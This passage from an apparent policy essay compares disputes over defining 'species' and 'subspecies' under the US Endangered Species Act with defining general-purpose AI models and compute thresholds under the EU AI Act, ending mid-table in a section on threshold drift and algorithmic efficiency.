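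Even the largest version of ESM3 fails the other condition of the European Commission's criterion, because it does not generate human language. The Commission also gives the example of a model of "physical systems", trained with 10^24 operations, which is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the guidelines offer no clear way to include ESM3. This slightly overstates the obstacle, since the guidelines allow for exceptional models that miss the criterion but are still general.

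The harder objection, which comes from the Act itself, is that all of ESM3's tasks concern proteins. If variety within one field were enough, a weather model that forecast rain, wind, storms and floods could be general-purpose too, and the word "general" would exclude very little. Annex XIII's reference to biological sequences is good evidence that legislators were thinking about biology, but it does not show that they meant to include specialised models, because it could equally refer to a chatbot that also reads and writes genetic sequences.

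A court would therefore probably find it easier to exclude ESM3 than to include it, however dangerous the model was. President Biden's 2023 order avoided this problem because its separate biology threshold, 10^23 operations, applied whether or not a model was general-purpose. The largest version of ESM3 would have exceeded that threshold, but the free version, by the formula, would not have.

Qureshi and colleagues suggest a similar separation for Europe, in which the Commission could designate a model under the Annex XIII criteria whether or not it was general-purpose. This would require amending the Act. The Commission could drop the language condition from its guidelines much sooner and without anyone else's approval, but a provider that disagreed could still ask the EU's courts to rule on what "general-purpose" means.

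## Disputes over what counts as a species under the Endangered Species Act

A court deciding whether a protein model is "general-purpose" would have little guidance beyond the word itself. American officials have had a similar problem since 1973, because the Endangered Species Act protects species but does not define what a species is.

The Endangered Species Act defines "species" to include subspecies and, in the text published by the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, any interbreeding "distinct population segment of any species" of vertebrate. The definition uses the word "species" without saying what one is, and the Act leaves "subspecies" undefined too. Officials cannot list a group of animals that is not a species, a subspecies or a distinct population segment, even if it is about to disappear.

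A federal regulation requires officials to rely on "standard taxonomic distinctions" and on the expertise of the Interior Department and of scientists who study the organisms, an approach that works well when the scientists agree.

### What biologists mean by a species

The *biological species concept* defines a species as a group of populations that interbreed in nature and are reproductively isolated from other such groups. The *phylogenetic species concept* defines it as the smallest group of populations that a biologist can tell apart by a unique combination of traits. *Species Definitions and the Endangered Species Act*, a chapter of a 1995 National Academies report requested by members of Congress, lists four more concepts.

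The choice of species concept affects how to classify a bird whose northern and southern populations look different but breed together where they meet. The populations are one species under the biological concept, perhaps with two subspecies, but may be two species under the phylogenetic concept. Most versions of the phylogenetic concept do not recognise subspecies, according to *Taxonomic Considerations in Listing Subspecies Under the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (Haig, Beever and colleagues, 2006).

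The National Academies committee traced much of the difficulty to the slow pace of evolution, which means that biologists have to name groups that are still changing. If a rising sea turned a small mountain range into a chain of islands, the populations cut off on each peak would gradually diverge and might eventually lose the ability to interbreed. Some kinds of organism diverge faster than others, so after a few thousand years a single island might have a new species of one animal, a new subspecies of another and an unchanged population of a third. If the sea then fell, some of these populations would merge with their relatives again.

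Interbreeding is a particularly poor test for plants. Many reproduce without sex, and some that botanists place in different genera can cross in the wild, while others that look nearly identical cannot. Botanists recognised the Malheur wire lettuce as a species because it mostly fertilises itself, differs from its parent species by one fixed gene variant, and has chromosomes that do not pair properly with the parent's in hybrids. Officials deciding whether a beetle is a separate species would rarely have such detailed evidence.

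Biologists who use different species concepts usually agree about full species, especially among vertebrates, but they disagree more about subspecies. Haig and colleagues found no universally accepted definition of a subspecies, and no list from a taxonomic society that stated standard criteria for recognising one. Practice also varies by field, so a fish specialist may classify as a species what an ornithologist would call a subspecies. In 2006, subspecies accounted for 43 percent of listed birds and more than two-thirds of listed mammals, but only 15 percent of US fish listings.

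Haig and colleagues found only one numerical definition of a subspecies, the "75 percent rule". Under it, a subspecies is valid if at least 75 percent of its members can be separated from all, or nearly all, members of the neighbouring population. Taxonomists disagree about the percentage and the number of traits to compare.

### When a population counts as a species

The 1973 Act let officials list any group of animals of the same species that shared an area and interbred. In 1978 Congress replaced this wording with "distinct population segment" and limited the category to vertebrates. Officials can therefore list an isolated population of trout, but not of butterflies or orchids. The National Academies committee saw no scientific reason for this limit.

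"Distinct population segment" is not a common scientific term, so the two agencies that administer the Act, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service, had to define it. Their *Policy Regarding the Recognition of Distinct Vertebrate Population Segments* (1996) has three tests.

The first is *discreteness*, which a population has if physical, ecological, behavioural or similar factors separate it markedly from the rest of its kind. Genetic evidence can help, but neither it nor complete isolation is required. A population can also be discrete if an international border divides it from others and the countries manage or protect the animal differently. The National Academies committee objected that such borders have no scientific basis. The agencies agreed that using them was a policy choice, but thought it reasonable for a national law. They rejected state borders,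 reasoning that a population that mattered only to one state did not belong in a national programme.

A discrete population must also have *significance* for the species or subspecies it belongs to. It might be significant because it lives in an unusual setting, differs markedly in its genes, or would leave a large gap in the range if it disappeared. The agencies left this list open because they could not foresee every case. Importance to the local ecosystem does not count, since nearly every native population has some. The significance test reflects a Senate committee's instruction to list populations separately only "sparingly". In 1996, about 30 of more than 300 listed native vertebrates were listed as separate populations.

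Only then do officials consider *status*, which means asking whether the population would be endangered or threatened if it were a species.

These tests can divide one species into several legal units. In *Friends of Animals v. Williams*, the D.C. Circuit considered the scarlet macaw, a parrot of Central and South America. The Fish and Wildlife Service had listed the northern subspecies as endangered. It split the southern subspecies into two populations and listed the more northern of the two as threatened. The other population was not in danger, but the Service treated it as threatened because it looks like the listed birds, and a poacher could claim to have confused them. An animal welfare group wanted the Service to consider using the same lookalike provision to raise the listed population from threatened to endangered. In August 2026 the court held that the provision applies only to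 unlisted species.

### A songbird on expensive land

The coastal California gnatcatcher lives in low scrub between Ventura County and northern Baja California, and developers want to build on much of this habitat. The Fish and Wildlife Service listed it as a threatened subspecies in 1993. According to 10,000 Birds' *Bird Litigation*, the listing depended on the bird's classification as a subspecies because the California gnatcatcher species as a whole was not in peril.

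In 2014 a group of builders and property owners asked the Service to remove the gnatcatcher from the list. They argued that it was not a real subspecies, not that it had recovered. They relied mainly on genetic studies by the biologist Robert Zink and his colleagues. The later study examined eight sections of nuclear DNA and found no groups that matched the named subspecies. In Zink's view, gnatcatchers vary gradually from north to south.

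McCormack and Maley (2015) reanalysed the data and reached the opposite conclusion. They found statistically significant differences at two of the DNA sections and thought that these, together with older evidence about the birds' appearance, supported recognising the subspecies. Zink, Groth and colleagues (2015) replied in *Geographic variation, null hypotheses, and subspecies limits in the California Gnatcatcher* that the differences at those two sections explained less than 6 percent of the genetic variation. The teams disagreed about which analyses to run and about how different two groups must be for the smaller one to count as a subspecies.

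The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service received more than 39,000 letters about the coastal California gnatcatcher, mostly form letters against delisting it. The Service hired a contractor to choose six independent experts and took no part in the selection. All six considered the subspecies valid, according to the Service's *12-Month Finding on a Petition To Delist the Coastal California Gnatcatcher* (2016). They noted that the gnatcatcher populations had probably diverged within the last 12,000 years, too recently for slowly changing sections of DNA to show much difference. They also rejected Zink's strict standard, under which all members of a group must share an ancestor that no other group shares. The main North American authority on bird names accepts subspecies that differ in appearance but not in the genes tested, if observers can assign individuals to them with high certainty.

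The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service kept the gnatcatcher's listing. Its decision was well supported but gave landowners little help in predicting future decisions, because the Service stated that its evaluation applied to this gnatcatcher and not to bird subspecies in general.

Some of the petitioners sued. In 2019 a federal court dismissed the case because none of them had shown the personal stake needed to bring it, so no judge ruled on their scientific argument.

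Better data have not ended the dispute. *Subspecies differentiation and range-wide genetic structure are driven by climate* (Vandergast, Kus and colleagues, 2022) analysed DNA from across the genomes of 184 birds, found two distinct groups, and concluded that the coastal subspecies was one of them. But the genetic break between the groups lies near the Mexican border, while the Service places 44 percent of the listed bird's range in Mexico. In the same year, Vázquez-Miranda and colleagues, whose team overlapped with Zink's, also used genomic data but concluded that the subspecies was not valid.

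### Hatchery salmon and wild salmon

In Oregon, both sides accepted that a population existed. They disagreed about whether officials could protect only part of it.

The National Marine Fisheries Service treats a group of Pacific salmon as a distinct population segment if it is an "evolutionarily significant unit". The group must breed in substantial isolation from others and form an important part of the species' evolutionary legacy. In 1998 the agency listed coho salmon on the Oregon coast as threatened. It had found that several hatchery stocks belonged to the same unit as the wild fish, but it listed only naturally spawned fish. It did not consider the hatchery fish essential to recovery because it aimed to restore runs that could survive without hatcheries.

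The Alsea Valley Alliance, a local group represented by the Pacific Legal Foundation, challenged the listing in *Alsea Valley Alliance v. Evans* (2001), and Judge Michael Hogan set it aside. He held that the Act did not allow the agency to define a distinct population segment and then list only some of its members, which would have protected some salmon but not genetically identical ones swimming beside them.

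Restrictions on logging, fishing and building along the coast depended on whether hatchery fish were counted. Hatcheries can release so many fish that including them in a simple count could make a failing run look healthy.

Under a policy it adopted in 2005, the agency includes hatchery fish in a unit if they have diverged little from the local wild fish, but it judges the risk of extinction mainly by whether the natural populations can sustain themselves. The agency listed the Oregon coast coho again in 2008, and a federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2009 in a case about steelhead trout. For threatened salmon, the agency also exempts hatchery fish with a clipped fin from the ban on take, so anglers may be allowed to keep them. The judge had stopped the agency from separating hatchery and wild fish in the listing, but it could still treat them differently when assessing their status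 and writing protective rules.

### The red wolf and its coyote ancestors

By the 1970s the last wild red wolves lived on the coast of Texas and Louisiana, where they were breeding with coyotes. The Fish and Wildlife Service captured the remaining animals, bred 14 of them, and in 1987 began releasing their descendants in North Carolina. Some landowners and state officials later opposed the programme.

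In 2016 vonHoldt and colleagues compared whole genomes and argued that the red wolf was a mixture of grey wolf and coyote, with more coyote ancestry than wolf. The Act does not mention hybrids, so opponents could argue that the government was spending money on an animal that was not a species. Fewer than fifty red wolves then lived in the wild, and their protection depended on the listing.

Congress told the Service to obtain an independent review. In 2019 a National Academies committee concluded that the red wolf is a valid species, based on its anatomy, behaviour, ecology and DNA. It found that living red wolves differ from both grey wolves and coyotes and descend partly from the historical red wolf population. The red wolf stayed on the list, though the committee warned that DNA from older specimens could change its conclusion.

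The red wolf would not necessarily have lost protection if the committee had answered differently. In *Is the Red Wolf a Listable Unit Under the US Endangered Species Act?*, Waples and colleagues (2018) considered each of the main theories of its origin. They found that it would qualify as a distinct population segment under all of them, because it would still be a discrete and significant population even if it was not a separate species.

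### The snail darter loses its name

In 1973 the biologist David Etnier discovered the snail darter, a small fish, in the Little Tennessee River. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, was building the Tellico Dam downstream, and its reservoir would have destroyed the fish's only known habitat. The Fish and Wildlife Service listed the fish as an endangered species in 1975. Three years later the Supreme Court held in *TVA v. Hill* that the Act barred the authority from completing the dam, even though the project had already cost more than $100 million.

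Congress exempted the dam in 1979, and the authority finished it. The snail darter survived because biologists had moved some to another river, and more populations were later found elsewhere. The Service removed the fish from the list in 2022 because it had recovered.

In January 2025 Ghezelayagh, Near and colleagues published a comparison of the snail darter with the stargazing darter, a fish found in Arkansas and Missouri. They found too little difference in DNA or anatomy to classify them as two species, and concluded that the snail darter is an eastern population of the stargazing darter.

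The Act could have stopped the dam even under the new classification. In 1975 it covered any group of fish of one species that shared an area and interbred, so the Service could have listed the Tennessee fish as a population. It could probably do the same today, because the fish lives far from its western relatives and losing it would leave a large gap in the range. The new classification would have mattered far more for an insect, because since 1978 the Act has not let officials list a population of insects.

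### A petition to fix the definitions

In November 2017 the Pacific Legal Foundation, which often represents property owners, and several allies asked the two agencies to define "species" and "subspecies" by regulation. Under the proposal, described in *A petition to resolve the Endangered Species Act taxonomy debate* (Schiff, 2017), a species would be a reproductively isolated group, as in the biological species concept. A group would count as a subspecies only if its members could be identified correctly at least 75 percent of the time, using genetic or other biologically significant traits.

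Schiff argues that landowners usually bear the cost of inconsistent decisions. He also reports a complaint that the agencies play a "numbers game" by dividing a species into several units. Each unit has fewer animals and a smaller range, which makes it more likely to qualify as endangered. He accepts that biologists will never all agree on definitions, because the terms depend partly on conservation policy. Since society cannot afford to protect every population, he would focus on those that matter most to biodiversity. He expects his definitions to lead to fewer listings.

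He is right that policy plays a part. The National Academies committee had written that science can measure how distinct a group is but cannot by itself determine how much distinctiveness is significant. That limit is a good reason for officials to make the decision openly, but it does not show that they should choose the petition's definitions.

Biologists had already made the main argument against such a rule, that no single definition fits all organisms. Reproductive isolation cannot define species among plants that reproduce without sex, and it is hard to test in populations that never meet. In its gnatcatcher decision, the Fish and Wildlife Service gave much the same reason for rejecting one set of criteria for every group. Haig and colleagues also wanted clearer standards, but proposed requiring geographically separate subspecies to meet the discreteness and significance tests from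 the 1996 policy. Their approach would let specialists use whatever evidence suits the organism.

A 75 percent rule could also produce more subspecies than its supporters expect. Dupuis and colleagues (2020) examined more than 54,000 genetic markers in the El Segundo blue, a listed butterfly from southern California. They confirmed that it was distinct, but also found six other equally distinct groups along the coast. With enough markers, researchers can tell many neighbouring populations apart, so a fixed percentage would become easier to meet as the technology improved.

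The agencies' regulation still contained neither definition when a related case reached a federal appeals court. In the D.C. Circuit's *New Mexico Cattle Growers' Association v. United States Fish and Wildlife Service* (2025), ranchers whose lawyers included Schiff challenged the listing of the southwestern willow flycatcher, another songbird whose rank Zink disputes. The Service had examined whether the birds' traits changed abruptly over a short distance, which suggests a subspecies, or gradually across the range. The ranchers argued that researchers could get either result by choosing which birds to include.

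The court answered that data selection and study design affect the results of all empirical research. It also noted that the ranchers had relied on the same test in their own petition to the Service. The law required only a reasonable decision with a reasonable explanation, and the Service had written a 91-page report.

Endangered Species Law and Policy's *Court of Appeals Affirms Service Decision to Retain Protections for Southwestern Willow Flycatcher* calls the ruling a reminder that judges still defer to agencies on technical questions, even though *Loper Bright* ended deference to them on what statutes mean. Congress left "subspecies" undefined, so most disputes about the word become technical, which gives the Service more freedom than a detailed definition would.

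Leaving the protected unit undefined has allowed officials to apply one law to wolves and wire lettuce, and to use genetic methods that did not exist in 1973. It has also allowed opponents to reopen a listing whenever a new method appears, and landowners cannot easily tell which standard the Service will use next. A rigid definition would create different errors. Strict reproductive isolation might exclude the red wolf because it breeds with coyotes, and the results of a percentage test would depend on how much DNA a laboratory had read. The 1996 policy on populations is a better model than a rigid definition or none at all, because it sets the questions officials must answer and requires them to explain their answers, but leaves open what evidence they may use. Regulators deciding what counts as one AI model could take a similar approach, though they would need firmer limits because a developer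 can redesign its product to suit the test.

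## Taxonomic inflation: longer species lists without new discoveries

When biologists divide one species into several, each new species has fewer animals than the old one and usually a smaller range. If threatened status depends partly on population size, the list of threatened species can grow even though nothing has changed in the wild.

Suppose a conservation agency treats any species with fewer than 10,000 animals as threatened. An antelope species with 12,000 animals is not threatened by this test. A taxonomist then reports that the animals in three separate valleys have differently shaped horns, and her colleagues accept them as three species of 4,000 each. The agency now counts three threatened antelope species where it had none, although the total number of animals has not changed.

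Isaac, Mallet and Mace (2004) used the term *taxonomic inflation* for a rise in the number of recognised species that happens because biologists have changed their criteria, without discovering anything new. They attributed most of the recent growth in species numbers to it, since taxonomists were promoting many known subspecies to full species. The three antelopes are an example if the taxonomist switched to the phylogenetic species concept, which requires only a consistent difference between populations. They are not an example if she found that the three kinds do not interbreed even where they meet, because then the old classification was wrong by its own standard.

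Real rules are less mechanical than the agency's. The Red List, the main global list of threatened species, applies its cut-off of 10,000 mature animals only to populations that are also declining. The Endangered Species Act has no cut-off, but officials applying it are still more likely to consider a small population endangered than a large one.

Splitting would have the opposite effect on AI models. Dividing a species brings more units under species rules because those rules protect small populations. Compute thresholds cover large models, so dividing one model into several could put all of them below the threshold, unless regulators count them together.

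### How much longer a list can get

In *The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies*, Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues (2004) searched the literature for groups of organisms that biologists had classified under both a phylogenetic species concept and another concept. The phylogenetic surveys recognised 48 percent more species, and these species had smaller populations and ranges. Biologists may be more likely to publish such comparisons when the choice of concept makes a difference, so the figure could overstate the effect of the species concept on organisms in general.

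Conservation costs could rise by more than 48 percent because of cut-offs, as with the antelopes, where the number of species tripled but the number of threatened ones went from zero to three. They could also rise by less, because one reserve may protect several of the new species. Some costs arise even if no species gains protection. Garnett and Christidis, in *Implications of changing species definitions for conservation purposes*, point out that whenever a species changes its name or boundaries, officials have to update schedules, regulations, maps and publications, partly with money they could have spent on conservation in the field.

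Inflation also varies between groups of animals. In 2007 Garnett and Christidis described it as a trend among mammals, especially primates, and to a lesser extent birds. Amphibian species counts were also rising quickly, but mostly because biologists were describing new species by conventional methods. Birds and mammals make up less than 1 percent of known biodiversity, and specialists in most other groups are still finding and describing species for the first time.

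### What happened when ornithologists split the world's birds

In 2014 and 2016 the ornithologists del Hoyo and Collar published a revised checklist of the world's birds, with 10.7 percent more species. BirdLife International, which assesses birds for the Red List, adopted it. In *The implications for conservation of a major taxonomic revision*, Simkins, Buchanan and colleagues compared the birds' Red List categories before and after the change. Excluding 35 birds new to science, the number of species rose from 10,048 to 11,086, but their average risk of extinction did not change significantly. Species created by splitting existing ones were less threatened on average than species the revision left alone, despite having smaller ranges.

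The likely reason is that ornithologists mostly split widespread birds that were in little danger. Simkins and colleagues could check this only for passerines, the group that includes songbirds and about 60 percent of all bird species, and they found that it was true there. Similarly, dividing an antelope species of 120,000 animals into three species of 40,000 would leave each far above the cut-off.

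Conservation agencies have to protect each threatened species, so their workload can grow even when the average stays the same. The total number of threatened bird species rose slightly. Of the 1,894 newly recognised species whose ranges the researchers mapped, 187 were threatened, and 21 of those had no protected area in their range. The revision was fairly modest. *The tempo and mode of the taxonomic correction process* (Vaidya, Lepage and Guralnick, 2018) cites an estimate that new species concepts and molecular methods could double the number of recognised bird species.

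Many of the splits had good evidence behind them. Other researchers have since examined 71 of them and supported 62, at least implicitly.

Some splits also restore species that earlier biologists had merged. Vaidya and colleagues counted 142 mergers and 95 splits north of Mexico in 127 years of changes to the standard checklist of North American birds. Ornithologists merged many species in the first half of the twentieth century, after they adopted the biological species concept, and often gave no explicit reason. Mergers have become much rarer since the 1970s, while splits have accelerated. Of the splits, 23 percent fully reversed an earlier merger and another 13 percent partly reversed one.

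Any claim about inflation therefore depends heavily on its starting date. The North American list had 875 species in 1956 and 851 in 2016, despite decades of splitting. Still, nearly two-thirds of the splits did not reverse an earlier merger, so ornithologists were doing more than correcting their predecessors' mistakes.

### The charge that activists list "fake" species

Anyone can petition the US government to list a species, or sue if it refuses. Critics suspect environmental groups of using this power to win protection for doubtful subspecies and populations that live where somebody wants to build.

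Berry Brosi, a biologist, and Eric Biber, a law professor, tested this suspicion in a 2012 study. They compared species that the government had listed after a petition or lawsuit with species that its agencies had chosen themselves. They used the agencies' own records of how threatened each species was, whether protecting it conflicted with development, and whether it was a full species or a smaller unit. According to Legal Planet's *On pretextual listings of species for protection under the Endangered Species Act* (2012), petitioners and litigants identified species in danger at least as well as the agencies did.

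In 2026, a widely shared social media post repeated the charge, calling it an "open secret" that activists invent endangered species to block infrastructure. It cited the snail darter, the fish that delayed the Tellico Dam. Biber returned to his data, which end in 2008, and published the percentages below in Legal Planet's *Fake species?*.

| Share of listed species | Chosen by the agencies | Listed after a petition or lawsuit |
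|---|---|---|
| Subspecies or populations | 14.9% | 23.4% |
| In conflict with development | 17.5% | 26.6% |
| In the highest threat category | 65.6% | 75.8% |
| In the highest threat category, among those in conflict with development | 73.5% | 84.8% |
| In the highest threat category, among subspecies or populations | 58.6% | 71.7% |

As the critics would expect, the first two rows show that environmental groups favoured smaller units and species that got in the way of development, though the differences are modest. But the species they chose were also in more danger, including those that got in the way of a project.

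The first two rows have another possible explanation. Schiff (2012), in *Does "democracy" help the Endangered Species Act?*, reports Brosi and Biber's view that the agencies pass over some species for political reasons, for example because an obscure animal has few supporters and protecting it would obstruct development. If so, petitioners would name many inconvenient species simply because the agencies had avoided them. The percentages don't show whether the pattern comes from the groups' strategy or the agencies' caution.

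Biber also checked whether activists were making animals look endangered just by dividing them into smaller groups. If so, listed subspecies should be more threatened than listed full species. But 65.6 percent of listed subspecies were in the highest threat category, compared with 72.6 percent of listed full species.

This is weaker evidence than it appears, because every animal in the data had already qualified for listing. The coastal California gnatcatcher, for example, would count in the data as a threatened animal that deserved its place, while a critic would call it a product of the classification. The study shows that petitioners chose animals that were in danger as classified, but it cannot show how many would have been in danger under a broader classification.

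### The incentive to promote a subspecies

Taxonomists have faced a similar accusation. In 1998 Robertson and Nunn split the albatrosses into many more species. Penhallurick and Wink (2004) argued that Robertson and Nunn had done so mainly because many countries' laws protect only full species.

Garnett and Christidis argued that taxonomists did not need to split species to secure protection, though they did not try to establish whether any had done so for that reason. They reviewed five international agreements and the wildlife laws of eleven jurisdictions. None definitively excluded units below the species, and most explicitly included them. These smaller units also received funding. In Australia, a third of the funds for threatened birds between 1992 and 1999 went to threatened subspecies of species that were themselves in little danger.

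American law also gives taxonomists little reason to inflate species lists, since it protects subspecies too. But promoting a subspecies to a full species can still help protect it. Haig and D'Elia (2010) point out in *Avian Subspecies and the U.S. Endangered Species Act* that the Fish and Wildlife Service's guidelines give full species priority over subspecies in both listing and recovery planning. Some poorer countries rely heavily on the Red List, which did not assess bird subspecies at the time because BirdLife lacked the resources. In those countries, a threatened subspecies might have gained official attention only if taxonomists promoted it.

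Even an unfounded suspicion can do harm. Garnett and Christidis feared that the public would see a sudden increase in species as scientific dishonesty and become less willing to pay for conservation. They added that if taxonomists change classifications for political reasons, elected politicians have a right to take part in those decisions.

### Lumping can remove protection

The opposite of splitting is *lumping*, in which biologists merge several species into one. If they merged the three antelope species again, the agency would remove all three from its list. If disease then killed every antelope in one valley, the agency would record that one species had shrunk by a third, even though a distinct kind of antelope had disappeared.

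Haig and D'Elia call this an error of underprotection and consider it a particular problem on islands, where biologists have often lumped similar birds from different islands into one species. Overprotection is the opposite error, in which biologists recognise too many units and officials spread their money too thinly. The two errors correspond to under-inclusive and over-inclusive definitions in other laws.

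A mistaken split can also hurt the animals. A small population cut off by a road or a farm may become inbred and need new animals from elsewhere. If officials have wrongly classified it as a separate subspecies, bringing in animals from a neighbouring population counts as crossing two protected units, which requires approval from the director of the Fish and Wildlife Service. Haig and D'Elia report that managers rarely use this option.

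Splitting a species can even take protection away. If a law lists an animal by its scientific name and taxonomists later split the species, only one of the new species keeps the old name. A court might decide that the law no longer covers the others, unless the law provides for such a change.

### Whether anyone should govern the list

In 2017 Garnett and Christidis argued in *Nature* that conservation was being hampered because no authority governed taxonomy. They wanted the International Union of Biological Sciences, a federation of scientific bodies, to create a process to "restrict the freedom of taxonomic action", with subcommittees to review taxonomic papers for compliance. In their view, unregulated changes wasted public money and damaged the credibility of science. They also warned that splitting a species encourages trophy hunters to pursue its smaller populations.

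More than 180 taxonomists signed *Taxonomy based on science is necessary for global conservation* (Thomson, Pyle and colleagues, 2018), a reply arguing that a species is a scientific hypothesis, which other researchers should be free to accept or reject as in any other field. They warned that a supervisory body could merge or split species to suit a political or economic agenda, and that conservationists, traders and politicians would all have reason to put pressure on it. It would also struggle with the workload, since biologists describe about 18,000 new species a year.

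Thomson and colleagues also found no evidence for several of the claimed harms. For example, the number of species in a group does not determine how much money it receives. Fishes were 11 percent of the species protected under the Endangered Species Act but received 61 percent of government funding. The taxonomists accepted that changing classifications can cause trouble for laws, and they proposed changing the laws. A statute that names a species could cite a particular published description of it, to make clear which animals the legislators meant even if biologists later divided them into several species. The law on the antelope would then cover the animals in all three valleys.

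Garnett and Christidis (2018) replied in *Science-based taxonomy still needs better governance* that they wanted taxonomists to test a proposed species before accepting it, and that they had no wish to stop anyone from publishing. They doubted that legislators would adapt their laws while biologists still disagreed about what a species is. They cited the Pacific Legal Foundation's petition as evidence that lawyers would impose a definition if scientists did not agree on one. Existing references were unreliable. CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered wildlife, was still using one bird list from 1975.

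This answer addresses the objection about academic freedom better than the one about politics. Taxonomists could publish whatever they liked, but the body that decided which species to accept would still influence which animals the law protected, so interest groups would still have a reason to lobby it. Citing a published description avoids that problem, though someone has to update the citation when the science improves, as the 1975 bird list shows.

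Despite their disagreement, both sides supported better global checklists. *Principles for creating a single authoritative list of the world's species* later proposed one, with independence from political and economic considerations as its first principle. *Widespread support for a global species list with a formal governance system* reported a global survey of taxonomists and people who use their work, which found a surprisingly high level of agreement that the world needs such a list.

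## How fixed compute thresholds come to cover the wrong models

A training compute threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations will cover a different set of models in 2028 than it did in 2024, even if nobody amends the law. This is *threshold drift*, a change in what a fixed definition covers as the world changes. One cause is that training runs are growing, so more models cross the threshold each year. The other is that developers need less computation to reach any given level of ability, so models as capable as the ones lawmakers worried about can stay below it.

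### More models above the line

In 2023, when EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 operations, the largest known training run was for Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25. Epoch AI puts the largest known run since then, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. The EU's threshold has therefore gone from a fifth of the largest known run to a fiftieth. Training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, so a threshold set equal to the largest run would be only a tenth of the largest run 17 months later.

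*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) counted about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP and none above 10^26 at the end of 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counted about 30 above 10^25 and 2 above 10^26 by April 2025. Epoch AI's own list, whose entries run to mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 and mentions 22 more that are probably, but not certainly, below it. All three counts rely on Epoch's data, so they are not independent.

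There are two main forecasts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first estimates the size of the largest training run in each future year by multiplying expected spending on chips, computation per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that the training compute of other models will be distributed below the largest run much as it has been since 2010, estimates how many notable models developers will publish, and draws that many at random from the distribution to count how many exceed the threshold. Kumar and Manning instead project the total computation used for AI, assign 30 to 40 percent of it to training released models, and divide that share among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

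| Date | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | About 20 | None known | Pistillo and Villalobos |
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 | Kumar and Manning |
| Mid-2025 | 33, plus 22 uncertain | 2, one of them speculative | Epoch AI |
| Start of 2027 (forecast) | – | About 30 | Epoch AI |
| Start of 2028 (forecast) | – | About 80 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028 (forecast) | 165 (range 103 to 306) | 81 (range 45 to 148) | Kumar and Manning |
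| 2030 (forecast) | – | 235 (scenarios from 61 to 528) | Epoch AI |

Even the lowest figure for 2030 is a large increase, and it assumes that investment stalls once companies finish the computing clusters they were already building. Coverage will therefore grow substantially even without an investment boom.

The number of models with legal duties can differ from these forecasts. The forecasts include Chinese models that nobody offers in Europe, which are outside the AI Act. They leave out models that developers never announce, as well as any new covered model that a company creates by heavily modifying an existing one. There are far fewer companies than models. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos thought fewer than ten developers had trained a model above 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

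### The same ability from less training

A developer with a better training method or cleaner data can reach the same test score with fewer operations. Researchers call this a gain in *algorithmic efficiency*, although much of it may come from the data. They can measure it by choosing a score and tracking the smallest training run that reaches it. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study of 231 models, estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The study covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

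Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations in January 2026, and the compute needed to match it halves every *h* months. After *t* months, matching it takes

10^26 × 2^(−t/h) operations.

The compute needed falls below 10^25 when t = h × log₂(10), or about 3.3 times the halving time. If compute halves every eight months, that takes about 27 months. More recently, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates and found that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, or halves every nine months. At that rate it takes 30 months, so by July 2028 a developer could build an equally capable model without triggering the EU's presumption of systemic risk. An equally capable model would fall below the 10^26 threshold in American state laws almost at once, because any gain in efficiency is enough.

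Other estimates give very different dates. The slowest rate comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, and the fastest from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by MIRI, a research institute that campaigns on AI risk. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers its rate from the falling prices of open models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a single scale. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates about sixfold a year, and Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold.

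| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for a given ability | Time until 10^26 becomes 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 4 years 11 months |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | 2 years 6 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | 2 years 1 month |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | 1 year 3 months |
| Epoch AI (Ho) | 10 times (range 2 to 50) | 1 year (range 7 months to 3 years 4 months) |
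| MIRI | 60 times | 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach holds the data and the size of the model fixed, so his figure leaves out the effect of better data, which Ho thinks accounts for most of the gain. *The Price of Progress*, which makes up half of Tadepalli's average, measures the cost of running models, and training thresholds don't count that. A regulator needs to know how much total training a given ability requires, whatever the reason that amount falls. Ho's estimate is the closest match because it includes training after the first stage, but he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The 30-month estimate is therefore more likely to be too long than too short, but it would be irresponsible to write either figure into a statute as an automatic adjustment.

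Efficiency gains may also depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained models with and without the main innovations of 2012 to 2023. An earlier study had estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold, but at small scale they could account for less than 100-fold. Much of the rest seems to appear only in large training runs. If so, a hobbyist benefits much less than a company training just under 10^25 FLOP, the kind of developer a regulator would most want to examine. This is uncertain because the researchers extrapolated from experiments far smaller than those training runs.

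If efficiency keeps improving, people whom no regulator is watching could eventually train dangerous models. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute thresholds would become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train such a model. As a rough guide, one of the data-centre chips that trained the hypothetical model Heron would complete about 1.6 × 10^22 operations in a year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today needs about 6,400 times as many. Even if chips did not improve, efficiency gains would close that gap in nine and a half years at Tadepalli's rate, or in just under four at Ho's.

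### Distillation, reasoning and longer answers

Some techniques save far more compute than a year of general progress does. In 2025, Pistillo and Villalobos estimated the savings from several of them, using experiments that other researchers had designed for different purposes.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute |
|---|---|
| Distillation and other reuse of an existing model | Up to about 10 times |
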